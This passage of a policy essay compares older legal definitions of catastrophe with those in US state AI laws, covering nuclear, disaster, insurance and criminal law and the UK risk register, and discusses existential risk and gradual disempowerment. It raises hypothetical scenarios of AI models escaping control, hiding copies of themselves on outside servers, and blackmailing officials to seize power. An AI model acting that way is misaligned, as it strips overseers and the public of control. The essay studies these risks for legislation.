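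The commission's long-standing criteria set numerical thresholds for both requirements. A release is substantial if, for example, someone outside the site could receive more than 20 rem to the whole body, four times the annual limit for a nuclear worker. Damage is substantial if five people outside the site die or go to hospital within 30 days, or if losses there reach $5 million.

The label makes it easier for victims to win compensation because the plant's operator gives up several legal defenses, including that it was not at fault. Victims then mainly have to prove that the accident caused their injuries. In 1980 the commission decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify, because too little radiation had left the plant. Insurers still paid the living expenses of families who had evacuated.

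A threshold of five people is reasonable when so little depends on it. Someone who thinks SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties is too high could similarly argue that the law mostly requires companies to assess and disclose risks, and that this is worth doing for smaller disasters too. But very few events at a nuclear plant could hospitalize five people nearby, whereas a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly hospitalize that many through bad medical advice alone. A threshold of five for AI might therefore cover so many ordinary harms that the rarer dangers get overlooked.

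### Disasters that overwhelm the authorities

Under the Stafford Act, the main US law on disaster relief, a "major disaster" is one the president judges damaging enough to warrant federal help on top of state and local resources. The state's governor must normally ask for that help first and find that the disaster is more than the state can handle.

US disaster law measures harm against the ability to cope with it. When the Federal Emergency Management Agency advises the president on aid for rebuilding public facilities, it compares the cost with the state's population. In fiscal year 2025 its benchmark was $1.89 per resident, or about $1.1 million for Wyoming (population roughly 577,000) and about $75 million for California (39.5 million). The benchmark is only one factor, and the president can ignore it.

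The act also limits major disasters to natural catastrophes and, "regardless of cause", fires, floods and explosions. An explosion at a chemical plant caused by an AI model would qualify, but the deaths of 400 patients after a model shut down hospital computers would not clearly qualify. The president could instead declare an "emergency", a looser category that normally brings less aid.

Congress added another term, "catastrophic incident", in a 2006 law that followed Hurricane Katrina. It means a natural or man-made disaster with "extraordinary levels" of casualties, damage or disruption that severely affects such things as the population, the economy, national morale or government functions. The term mainly guides federal planning. Its definition sets no numerical thresholds, but it covers more kinds of harm than the state AI laws do. A long shutdown of the country's payment networks could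 qualify by disrupting the economy, even if it destroyed little property.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also covers disruption. The act defines an "emergency" as an event or situation that *threatens* serious damage to human welfare or the environment in some part of the UK, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare can include deaths, homelessness or disruption to the supply of money, food or water.

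Because of the word "threatens", an emergency can exist before anyone is hurt. The act also requires bodies such as councils and emergency services to assess the risk of emergencies "from time to time", according to Hillingdon Resilience Forum's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register*. The act takes capacity into account, as the Stafford Act does, since a council's planning duties generally apply only to emergencies that would seriously obstruct its work or make it redeploy staff or find extra resources. The UK government has called for views on an upcoming review of the act, according to its progress report (2026).

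### Fifty-one deaths on the UK's scale

The UK's National Risk Register is a public list of the most serious emergencies the country could face. Officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one, meaning the worst plausible version after discounting highly unlikely variations. They score its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) in seven areas, such as human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine the scores.

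The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) includes sample figures for deaths, casualties and economic cost, so the American thresholds can be placed on its scale. The table uses an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, but $1 billion would stay in the same band unless the pound fell to about a dollar.

| Harm | Band on the UK scale | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 51 deaths | 41–200 deaths | 3, moderate |
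| 51 serious injuries, no deaths | 17–80 casualties | 2, limited |
| $1 billion (about £750 million) | Hundreds of millions of pounds | 3, moderate |
| 2,000 deaths, the low end of OpenAI's "thousands" | More than 1,000 deaths | 5, catastrophic |
| $200 billion (about £150 billion), the low end of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" | Tens of billions of pounds, the highest band | 5, catastrophic |

A harm that barely counts as catastrophic in California is moderate or limited in Britain, at least when measured by deaths and cost. Britain's top level starts at about 20 times as many deaths as California's threshold. The 2026 edition of the National Risk Register appears to keep the same bands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that "moderate" still means up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

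This doesn't prove that California's threshold is too low, because "moderate" in the register means moderate for a national emergency, and the register leaves out anything too small to matter nationally. Its economic costs can also include lost working hours, which the state laws probably don't count. Still, anyone who hears that a company has found a "catastrophic risk" is likely to imagine something closer to the British meaning.

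The graded scale also avoids some odd results of the state thresholds. Fifty deaths score 3 and 51 serious burns score 2, but only the burns qualify under the state laws. An attack that kills 45 people and destroys $950 million of property falls just short of both state thresholds. It would score 3 on both measures, and officials would not have to treat it differently from a slightly larger attack.

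Officials score likelihood separately, as the chance that a scenario will occur at least once in the next five years, or two years for malicious acts. A score of 1 means less than 0.2 percent, and a score of 5 means more than 25 percent. An attack that would kill 20,000 people, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, or about 0.02 percent over two years, would score 1 for likelihood and 5 for deaths. A company might dismiss it as too remote under SB 53, but it would still appear on the British chart, in the corner for low-likelihood, high-severity events.

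### How the UK rates AI

The UK's National Risk Register doesn't score AI because it covers "acute" risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) classes the evolving impact of AI as a "chronic" risk, along with climate change and resistance to antibiotics. Chronic risks gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. The government's separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them.

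The British government treats AI itself as a gradual problem, almost the reverse of the American state laws, which leave out most gradual harm.

There is a good argument for the British approach, because the register helps people prepare for consequences, and a hospital needs the same backup generators whether a storm or a rogue model cuts off its electricity. Officials also have to consider how AI could worsen each acute risk, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier. But preparing for consequences doesn't help a regulator prevent a model from going rogue, and the public register has no entry that shows how likely officials think such an event is. Officials do study the question, however. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Jarvis (2026) mentions a separate government register of AI risks that includes loss-of-control scenarios.

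### The crime of causing a catastrophe

The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, makes it a crime to cause a catastrophe by explosion, fire, flood, release of poison gas or any other means of causing "potentially widespread injury or damage". The code sets no casualty threshold, but New Jersey's adaptation of the offense counts injury as widespread if five or more people suffer serious bodily injury.

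The code also punishes people who recklessly *risk* a catastrophe. Recklessness roughly means knowingly ignoring a substantial and unjustified risk. Criminal law is an exception among the older systems because a court can apply the definition even when no catastrophe occurred.

Two matching New York bills from February 2026 would apply this idea to companies. They define catastrophe in nearly the same words as the code (LegiList, *Establishes the crime of corporate catastrophe*, 2026). According to an automated summary in BillTrack50's *NY A10210* (2026), directors, officers and managers could commit a felony by recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe, and their company would lose the right to do business in the state for at least 20 years. Neither bill has left committee.

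The bills' summaries don't mention AI, but "any other means" could include it. Suppose a company's directors know from tests that their model can guide novices through making a nerve agent, and they release it without safeguards. The company might comply fully with SB 53 if it disclosed the danger honestly and its safety framework allowed the release, but the directors could face prison under the New York bills. A prosecutor would still have to prove what the directors knew, and the directors could argue that the model's benefits justified the risk.

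### What AI law could borrow

The older definitions differ partly because different decisions depend on them.

| Term | How much harm? | Who decides? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS catastrophe | More than $25 million insured, across many policyholders and insurers | PCS | Industry-wide loss estimates |
| Certified act of terrorism | More than $5 million insured | Treasury Secretary | The Treasury may share losses |
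| Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | Substantial radiation, plus five people dead or in hospital or $5 million in losses | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Operators lose legal defenses |
| Major disaster | More than the state can handle | President | Federal aid |
| Catastrophic incident | "Extraordinary", with no figure | No single official | Federal planning |
| UK emergency | "Serious damage", which may only be threatened | Public bodies, for their own planning | Duties to assess and plan |
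| UK register, level 5 | For example, more than 1,000 deaths | Government departments, with outside experts | Priorities for planning |
| Model Penal Code catastrophe | "Widespread" injury or damage | Courts | Criminal punishment |

An official's declaration would be a poor test of which risks a developer must assess, because the developer has to know before release, when there is nothing to declare. It could work well for incidents. If California officials had been able to declare the Hugging Face intrusion a critical safety incident, they could have demanded a report without having to show that the intrusion fit a fixed list. But officials might use such a power too rarely, since the Treasury has not certified any attack in more than 20 years.

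Capacity to cope is also a poor test for developers to apply, because they can't know where an attacker will strike. Sixty people with nerve-agent poisoning might overwhelm a rural county but not Los Angeles. State emergency managers do know what their hospitals can handle, so they could use capacity to decide which disclosed risks to prepare for first.

Insurance and nuclear law offer more guidance on what counts as a single incident. Insurers of the World Trade Center went to court over whether the two plane strikes were one occurrence or two, with each occurrence covered for about $3.5 billion. In 2004, juries reached different answers for different insurers, depending on the wording of their policies. Many contracts between insurers now avoid such disputes with an "hours clause", which treats all losses from the same cause within a set period, often 72 hours, as one event.

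If a model attacked ten hospitals, one a day, and killed 40 patients at each, a 72-hour clause would count three attacks as one event with 120 deaths, above the threshold of 50. If the model attacked one hospital every four days, each attack would count as a separate event with 40 deaths, and none would reach the threshold.

TRIA's triggers would also cover the slower campaign, because they set a low minimum for each attack and a higher one for the year's total. An AI law could similarly count every incident with at least ten casualties toward a yearly threshold of 50. The nuclear criteria, which treat "one or more related happenings" as one event, would also cover both versions, though people could still argue about which happenings are related.

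The UK register is the most useful model for assessing risks in advance, because officials designed it for events that haven't happened. AI developers could report the reasonable worst case for each danger, with separate scores for impact and likelihood, and regulators could then compare developers.

The method relies on evidence that may not exist for AI. Officials can estimate the chance of a flood from decades of records, but nobody has records of models permanently escaping control. The UK government doesn't score chronic risks this way because it considers the method less effective for systemic, lasting problems. Discounting "highly unlikely variations" could also exclude the extreme outcomes that worry some AI researchers most.

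Terrorism is a better comparison for loss of control than flooding, because past attacks are also a weak guide to future ones. Officials estimate the likelihood of an attack from attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists three similar conditions for active loss of control: a harmful propensity, the necessary capabilities and a deployment that gives the system access. Likelihood scores based on these conditions would be rough, but a rough score that others can challenge is more informative than a company's bare statement that a risk is not material.

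### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI. The law firm Fenwick explains that a cyber policy could pay for a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology company's liability policy could pay for its software errors. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and many now want to replace it with terms that explicitly cover or exclude AI risks.

In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which pay when other people sue a business over injuries or damage. The exclusions apply to any "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* (2026). The insurer Berkley goes further with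 an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. According to the law blog Policyholder Pulse, it applies to claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use or development of AI, or statements about AI.

These definitions are much broader than those in the state laws. They have no training threshold, so they apply to small models as well as frontier models. They also have no severity threshold, so they exclude a $10,000 claim over a chatbot's false statement as well as a $1 billion claim over an explosion. The causal link they require is weaker too. An insurer could argue that victims' claims arose out of generative AI even if a model only tidied up a terrorist's notes.

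Insurers don't have to use the new standard AI exclusions, and cyber or property policies may still pay for some AI losses (Jones Day, *AEye on Coverage*, 2026). One person quoted by Big “I” expected 95 percent of insurers to adopt the exclusions immediately. By July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) described a less settled market, in which the spread of the exclusions could depend on what customers choose to buy. Some insurers may instead cover AI for an additional premium, according to Carrier Management (2026), and Munich Re and Armilla already offer AI policies.

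If property insurers adopted similar exclusions, the industry's PCS measure would become unreliable for AI disasters because it counts only insured losses. A model could destroy $1 billion worth of property across a city without causing a PCS catastrophe if few of the owners had cover. Insurers' withdrawal from terrorism cover after 2001 led Congress to create TRIA. A similar program for AI would need a new definition of the events it covered, because TRIA's definition requires an effort to coerce, and a model could cause a disaster by accident or for reasons nobody understands.

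## Existential risk and what legal definitions leave out

An existential risk is the risk of a disaster from which humanity could never recover. Insurers and emergency planners mostly define disasters that leave people able to rebuild. The definitions of catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois law don't mention existential risk. They presumably still cover some of the ways AI could cause extinction, because a law that covers 51 casualties should also cover eight billion. That reasoning fails for other ways AI could cause extinction, and for permanent catastrophes that people survive.

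### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential definition of an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasts this with "endurable" disasters. A ten-year Nazi-style empire would be endurable in his sense because humanity could eventually recover, though he stresses that it would be horrible.

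In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilization that survivors can't reverse, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization continues in a terrible form. He defines existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that he doesn't mean "humanity" to exclude the value of other animals or of our successors.

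The word "potential" is hard to define. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a world dictatorship that has a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. If humanity's potential is the best future still open to it, the dictatorship has destroyed none of that potential, because a free future remains possible. Greaves prefers to measure expected value, which weights each possible future by its probability. If a free future is worth 100, a permanent dictatorship is worth 0, and freedom was certain before the takeover, then the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 1.

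"Global catastrophic risk" is a wider term than "existential risk." *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan et al., 2024) cites a paper written for the UN's disaster agency that sets the threshold at more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example and treats existential risk as a subset.

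Even thresholds this high can include familiar harms. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, and heart disease and strokes kill more than 20 million. Willis and colleagues infer that the UN paper must be about only new and sudden events. They don't accept that limit, partly because AI could cause a collapse through harms that accumulate slowly.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

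Congress defined "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defense act. Title 6 of the U.S. Code now defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This is narrower than Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, which also cover a permanent world dictatorship.

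Such a dictatorship would probably still count as a global catastrophic risk, which covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The original Senate bill also included events that "destroy" civilization, according to ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). Dropping the word probably didn't narrow the definition, because any event that destroys civilization also harms it. The act sets no casualty figure. Its examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and "emerging technologies", but it doesn't name AI.

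The act gives the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) two main tasks. They must send Congress a report every ten years that estimates how likely these disasters are over the next 30 years and how bad they would be. They must also add a strategy to federal emergency plans for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, even if much of the country's critical infrastructure stops working for a long time. The act doesn't require anything of AI developers.

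A research center that RAND operates for the department produced the first assessment. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, dates its publication to about the end of October 2024, some ten months after the legal deadline. In the assessment, Willis and colleagues concluded that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe was "deeply uncertain" and that there was little evidence for estimating it. They expected AI to worsen existing dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, but found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over from humans within 30 years. They also cited a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was a 5 percent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

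The assessment lists response and recovery options for the other five hazards it studied, but marks this category "not applicable" for AI because the possible pathways are so uncertain. Gruetzemacher has since proposed a range of responses to loss of control, from isolating a single system to cutting off power across a region.

The finding about takeover also predates the Hugging Face intrusion, which is evidence about some of the abilities and behavior a takeover would need, though it doesn't show that AI could take over the world. The act doesn't require the next assessment until December 2033.

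### From 51 casualties to eight billion

Ten million deaths is 200,000 times the casualty threshold in the state laws, and $10 trillion is 10,000 times the property threshold. Yet the laws add no new duties at those higher levels. Under SB 53, a large developer has the same duties whether its model might kill 60 people or everyone.

The California Legislature found that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but no duty in the statute implements this. A court can set a higher fine for a more severe violation, but the cap is $1 million however many lives are at stake.

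A remote risk can still meet the definition partly because the disaster would be so large. If courts judge whether a risk is "material" by both its probability and its severity, a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing eight billion people (8,000 expected deaths a year) should qualify, while the same chance of killing 60 people should not.

### Losing power without losing lives

The state laws count deaths, serious injuries and property losses, but a permanent catastrophe need not involve any of them. Suppose an escaped AI system takes control of the world's governments by blackmailing officials. It keeps everyone fed, healthy and safe, but prevents people from ever organizing to replace it. Ord could call this an unrecoverable dystopia if such lives had little value. The state definitions would not cover this outcome, even though the system evaded control, because nobody has been hurt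 and the loss of political freedom is not a property loss.

Even if a real takeover would almost certainly kill more than 50 people, the law would apply only because of the deaths in the fighting. A developer could therefore comply by assessing the fighting while ignoring what came afterward.

Barrett and colleagues attribute another view to Gomez, that losing control of AI is a harm in itself and worth preventing whatever else happens. On this view, the blackmail case is plainly a serious harm. The state laws instead treat evading control as one way that some other harm can come about.

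### Change without an incident

Barrett and colleagues also distinguish decisive loss of control, a quick and open takeover, from accumulative loss of control, in which threats and weaknesses build up over years. The single-incident rule fits the decisive kind much better than the accumulative kind.

The 2022 act also refers to "events or incidents", but Willis and colleagues read it to include slow harms. One of them, Benjamin Boudreaux, said at a RAND event that AI might be a "slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens the institutions and agency people need. A state court could less easily read its state's statute to include slow harms, because the word "single" would then mean very little.

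### People who never exist

If AI caused human extinction, about eight billion people would die. Extinction could also prevent perhaps 80 trillion future lives, according to an estimate by the philosopher William MacAskill that Willis and colleagues cite. On that estimate, the deaths a state law could count equal one ten-thousandth of the future lives prevented.

The definition in the state laws can cover some future people, because it does not require victims to be alive when the incident happens. If a model helped terrorists release a virus that was still killing people 30 years later, the victims could include people born after the attack. The laws leave out people who never exist because of a catastrophe, and people who grow up under a permanent dictatorship without being injured by it.

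Lawmakers would have to take sides in a philosophical dispute to count those losses. Greaves explains that extinction is enormously bad if the value of a future is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives in it. It is less clear how bad extinction is on "person-affecting" views, which roughly hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone.

### Does a threshold of 50 already cover extinction?

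The case for leaving the definitions alone can be put as a short argument:

1. Human extinction would involve the deaths of more than 50 people.
2. The state laws cover any AI risk that could kill more than 50 people.
3. So the state laws cover any risk of human extinction from AI.

This works for the kind of sudden disaster many people imagine. Suppose a model escapes its developer, designs a virus and tricks a laboratory into making it, and a single release kills everyone within a year. The deaths all arise from one incident, and the model has evaded control. If the developer's tests make this a foreseeable and material risk, the developer has to assess it. Adding the word "extinction" to the statute would not extend its coverage.

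But the second premise is false, because a risk must also fit a listed pathway and avoid the exclusions. Willis and colleagues describe a decision-support system that wrongly reports an incoming nuclear attack, leading a human commander to retaliate. Billions could die within hours or over the following years. Yet the model didn't evade control, a person made the decision, and a false alarm hardly counts as "expert-level assistance" with a weapon. If the commander were American and acted lawfully, the exclusion for federal activity would also apply.

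Gradual disempowerment is a more general problem for the argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could slowly erode human influence over society's main systems, to the point of existential catastrophe. Ordinary incentives could be enough to cause this, without a hostile AI system or any single transformative advance.

Suppose AI systems from 40 companies take over nearly all the work in a country over 30 years, including the work of its police and civil service. The government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of workers. People still vote, but officials can ignore them without consequence, since the country no longer needs their labor or cooperation. Every step is legal and most are popular, but by the end nobody can reverse the change.

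This case does not meet almost any part of the state definition. It involves no deaths, no property damage and no single incident, and people may even be richer. No model evaded control, because people handed it over, which is passive loss of control. Each of the 40 companies could argue that the outcome would have been the same without its models.

A defender could accept all this and point out that the argument was only about extinction, which the case doesn't involve. But extinction could also be gradual. If the AI-run economy slowly stopped producing enough food and medicine for people, the population might shrink to zero over a century. Far more than 50 people would die, so the first premise would be true, but their deaths would not come from a single incident.

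How much this gap matters depends on how likely such scenarios are. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, noting that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A public backlash or a long technical setback could interrupt the process. The EU's definition of systemic risk could more easily include gradual disempowerment, though a provider would still have to connect it to its own model.

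### Reasons to leave existential risk out

The need for proof is the most serious obstacle to including existential risk in legal definitions. Willis and colleagues described scenarios of catastrophe from very capable AI as "thought exercises" rather than concerns based on evidence. A regulator who disagreed with a company's estimate of extinction risk would have little evidence to cite, whereas experts can test whether a model helps people make a nerve agent. Willis and colleagues recommend more federally funded research partly because this uncertainty doesn't show that AI is safe.

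Leaving extinction out may also win votes. A legislator who finds extinction far-fetched can still support a bill about hacking and biological attacks. The 2022 act is some evidence against this, since it uses the term "existential risk" and, as Pielke notes, passed with support from both parties. However, it only called for officials to study and plan. Companies might lobby much harder against a law that held them responsible for human extinction.

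Another argument is that smaller disasters give warning of larger ones. If a model that could kill everyone would probably first kill 60 people or try to escape, a law aimed at those events also protects against extinction. This is plausible for sudden loss of control, because the same weakness in a company's safeguards could lead to either outcome. It is much less plausible for gradual disempowerment, because the early signs might look like improvements, such as rising profits and shorter waiting times.

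Courts can enforce SB 53 without waiting for a catastrophe, because it penalizes failures to publish, report and tell the truth. For example, a judge can decide whether a company hid an internal estimate of extinction risk without deciding whether the estimate was right. A law that only let victims sue for compensation would be poorly suited to extinction risk, because courts are used to harm they can observe and could not hear a case after extinction.

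There is also a moral objection to giving distant possibilities too much weight. The political scientist Joseph Nye, whom Willis and colleagues quote from a book on nuclear ethics, warned of a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". If preventing extinction always came first, it could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today. This is a good reason to keep existential risk from overriding every other concern in a statute, but it doesn't justify omitting that risk altogether.

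### Reasons to include it

Bostrom takes nearly the opposite view, arguing in a passage that Willis and colleagues quote that reducing existential risk should be a "dominant consideration" for anyone with an impersonal concern for humankind. Willis and colleagues also cite Jason Matheny's argument that preventing extinction could have a high expected value even if extinction is very unlikely, because so many future lives depend on it.

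A legislature could make duties grow with the stakes without going that far. For example, it could keep the 50-casualty threshold for disclosure and require an outside review before a company trains or uses a model that poses a material risk of more than 10 million deaths. Applying the higher threshold would rarely require a precise count, because a company assessing the risk of a man-made pandemic wouldn't need to know whether it would kill 9 million people or 11 million.

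The other main reason is that some mistakes can't be corrected. Ziosi and her coauthors recommend using disclosure to gather evidence for better laws, which is sensible for disasters after which a legislature can still function. But *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024) lists "an irreversible loss of human control" among the risks of advanced AI, and after such a loss it might be impossible to pass a better law.

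### How a clause on irreversible harm might read

A legislature that wanted to close these gaps could add a second category alongside "catastrophic risk". One possible wording is:

> "Irreversible risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that one or more frontier models will contribute to human extinction or, suddenly or gradually, leave the public unable to correct or replace AI systems on which essential services or government depend, with no realistic prospect of regaining that ability within 20 years.

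The words "suddenly or gradually" mean that the definition doesn't require a single incident. Because it also refers to "one or more" models, 40 companies whose models jointly cause a loss can't each avoid responsibility by blaming the other 39. The test is whether people can correct or replace the systems, so it doesn't cover ordinary dependence on useful technology. For example, a hospital that relies on AI but can switch to another supplier in a month hasn't suffered an irreversible loss.

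The 20-year limit exists because nobody could prove that a loss was permanent. Greaves makes this point about a dictatorship that takes over the world with the help of AI. Soon after the takeover, nobody could be certain that the dictatorship would last, however likely that seemed. She also considers a secret lock-in, where a dictatorship is already permanent but people don't yet know it. The catastrophe is the takeover, not the later discovery. A statute should make the same distinction by requiring companies to assess the danger of a catastrophe in advance and starting any reporting deadline when they discover one.

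Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from cases where it is "impossible", which suggests a lower tier for the former. A case could move between tiers without any change to the model. If power stations had shutdown controls that only people could physically operate, an otherwise irreversible loss of control might become possible to reverse, but at great cost. A risk assessment would therefore have to consider a country's defenses as well as a model's abilities.

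Some of the evidence would come from tests. A company could measure whether its model can hide working copies of itself on outside computers and how many of those copies investigators find. A power company could run the grid without AI for a weekend. Officials could record how often human reviewers overrule an AI system and whether their decisions take effect. If reviewers at a benefits office rejected 8 percent of an AI system's decisions one year and none five years later, the system might have improved, or the reviewers might have stopped checking. Officials could plant errors in the system's decisions to help determine which had happened.

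A developer can run the tests on its own model, but it can't measure how much a whole country depends on 40 companies' systems. A government body that could demand data from all the companies would be better suited to that task. Congress could add this measurement to the assessments under the 2022 act, but it would have to shorten the ten-year cycle, because a country could lose its ability to manage without AI between reports.

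## The objection that the definitions are too vague

A clause on irreversible harm would give developers more terms to interpret, and industry groups already complain that they can't tell what the existing ones mean. Their objection has four steps:

1. People must be able to tell in advance what a law requires of them.
2. Words such as "foreseeable", "material", "meaningful human oversight" and "evading the control" have no settled application to AI.
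3. Nobody can measure the probability of a disaster that has never happened.
4. So developers cannot know whether they are complying.

The first step is hard to dispute, and the third is largely true. The second is only partly true, because courts have interpreted "foreseeable" and "material" for generations, though not in cases about software that evades control. The inference from these steps to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that a developer must apply the definitions correctly to comply. That was much truer of SB 1047 than it is of the laws now in force.

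### Who has made the objection

An early version of SB 1047 asked developers to determine whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability, and to certify any such finding under penalty of perjury. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained of "little to no certainty" about which models the bill covered. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by June 2024 the coalition was objecting to "vague and impractical" requirements that carried potential criminal liability.

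Legislative staff partly agreed with the objection. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, calls the language on developers' obligations "arguably overly vague". It notes that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law but raises concern about how many of the bill's definitions relied on it. Senator Wiener had deliberately left one definition open because nobody could yet list all the safety guidance that developers should follow.

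Some of the problems were easy to fix. The bill required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the Assembly committee's staff found a dictionary definition of "refrain" that suggested developers only had to try not to. Their amendments turned the clause into a plain prohibition.

Precise terms can also be hard to apply. The Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the $500 million damage threshold would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". A test of a model's hacking skills, for example, doesn't produce a dollar figure.

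The California Legislature's July 2025 analysis of SB 53 reproduces two letters that make this objection. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overreaching". It warned that without "clear technical criteria" for what counts as evading human control, companies could be investigated for what a model might enable rather than what it had done. But the group objected to the phrase "materially likely", which does not appear in the analysis's summary of the definition. It also said the standard lacked objective thresholds, although the draft included figures of 100 people and $1 billion.

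The Chamber of Commerce coalition had a better case. It pointed out that the draft used three overlapping terms ("catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "dangerous capability"). It also thought that covering harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" was contradictory. Lawmakers then dropped "dangerous capability" as a separate term and shortened the longer phrase to "single incident", which is not much clearer.

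By September the coalition had acknowledged improvements. In its letter, which the California Legislature reproduced in an analysis that month, its complaint about subjective wording concerns the whistleblower rule. The rule protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, terms the coalition calls "inherently subjective". Yet the same letter cites existing federal protection for people who report "substantial and specific dangers". Federal employees have had protection in nearly those words for decades.

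Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a related complaint in June 2025, when he criticized the first RAISE Act as too broad. The act could also be criticized as vague, because developers would have had to guess when a court would call a user's attack a "probable consequence" of their activities.

### "Other grave harms"

The objection applies most clearly to the last item in the list of critical harms in California's SB 1047. The bill's final text describes this item as "other grave harms to public safety and security" of "comparable severity" to the harms listed before it. A developer could at least try to estimate deaths and dollar losses for the earlier items, but this one has no unit of measurement.

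Suppose a model helps hackers publish the home address of every undercover police officer and protected witness in California. Nobody has died yet, and moving them all would cost far less than $500 million. The leak is plainly a grave harm to public safety, but careful lawyers could disagree about whether it is as severe as mass casualties. The developer would have needed an answer before release, because the bill banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If the computing power used to train the model had cost $300 million, the maximum penalty would have been $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for a later one.

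SB 53 has no such clause. Its list of pathways ends with evading control in AGORA's copy of the law, and New York and Illinois use the same closed list.

### What Newsom's veto message said

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not call the bill vague or criticize its definition of critical harm. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, and that it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

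The European Audiovisual Observatory, which monitors media law, reported that Newsom vetoed the bill because its application and consequences were unclear. But the passage it quotes in support is about where people use AI systems, not about unclear wording.

If anything, the message supports less precise definitions. Newsom wanted rules that could "keep pace with the technology", and general wording usually stays applicable longer than detailed lists. He also contrasted the bill's computing threshold with an approach based on a system's "actual risks". That approach might well be better, but it would replace the bill's most precise test with a much less precise one.

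### The American test for vagueness

American courts can invalidate a statute as "void for vagueness" under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required contractors to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the locality, because people of common intelligence would have to guess what that rate was. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Court said the doctrine is mainly meant to give people fair warning and to give officials standards that prevent arbitrary enforcement. It nevertheless upheld a ban on noise that disturbed schools, because no law can be mathematically certain.

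The test is looser for civil rules about business. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the court upheld a licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can look up the rules before they act and may be able to ask the regulator what they mean, and that civil penalties are less serious than criminal ones. The test is also looser for rules that punish only people who knew what they were doing, but stricter for rules that threaten free speech.

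In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the catch-all clause in a federal law that increased prison sentences for people with certain earlier convictions. The law listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any other crime that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". That last item was too vague because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime instead of looking at what the defendant had done, and because the listed crimes differed too much to show how much risk was enough. SB 1047's catch-all had a similar structure, but its listed harms were more alike and its penalties were civil, so a court might have upheld it.

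SB 53's clause on "evading the control" of a developer or user should be easier to defend. The penalties are civil and fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford legal advice. The clause also has a clear central meaning, which covers a model that hides copies of itself on outside servers while its developer tries to delete them.

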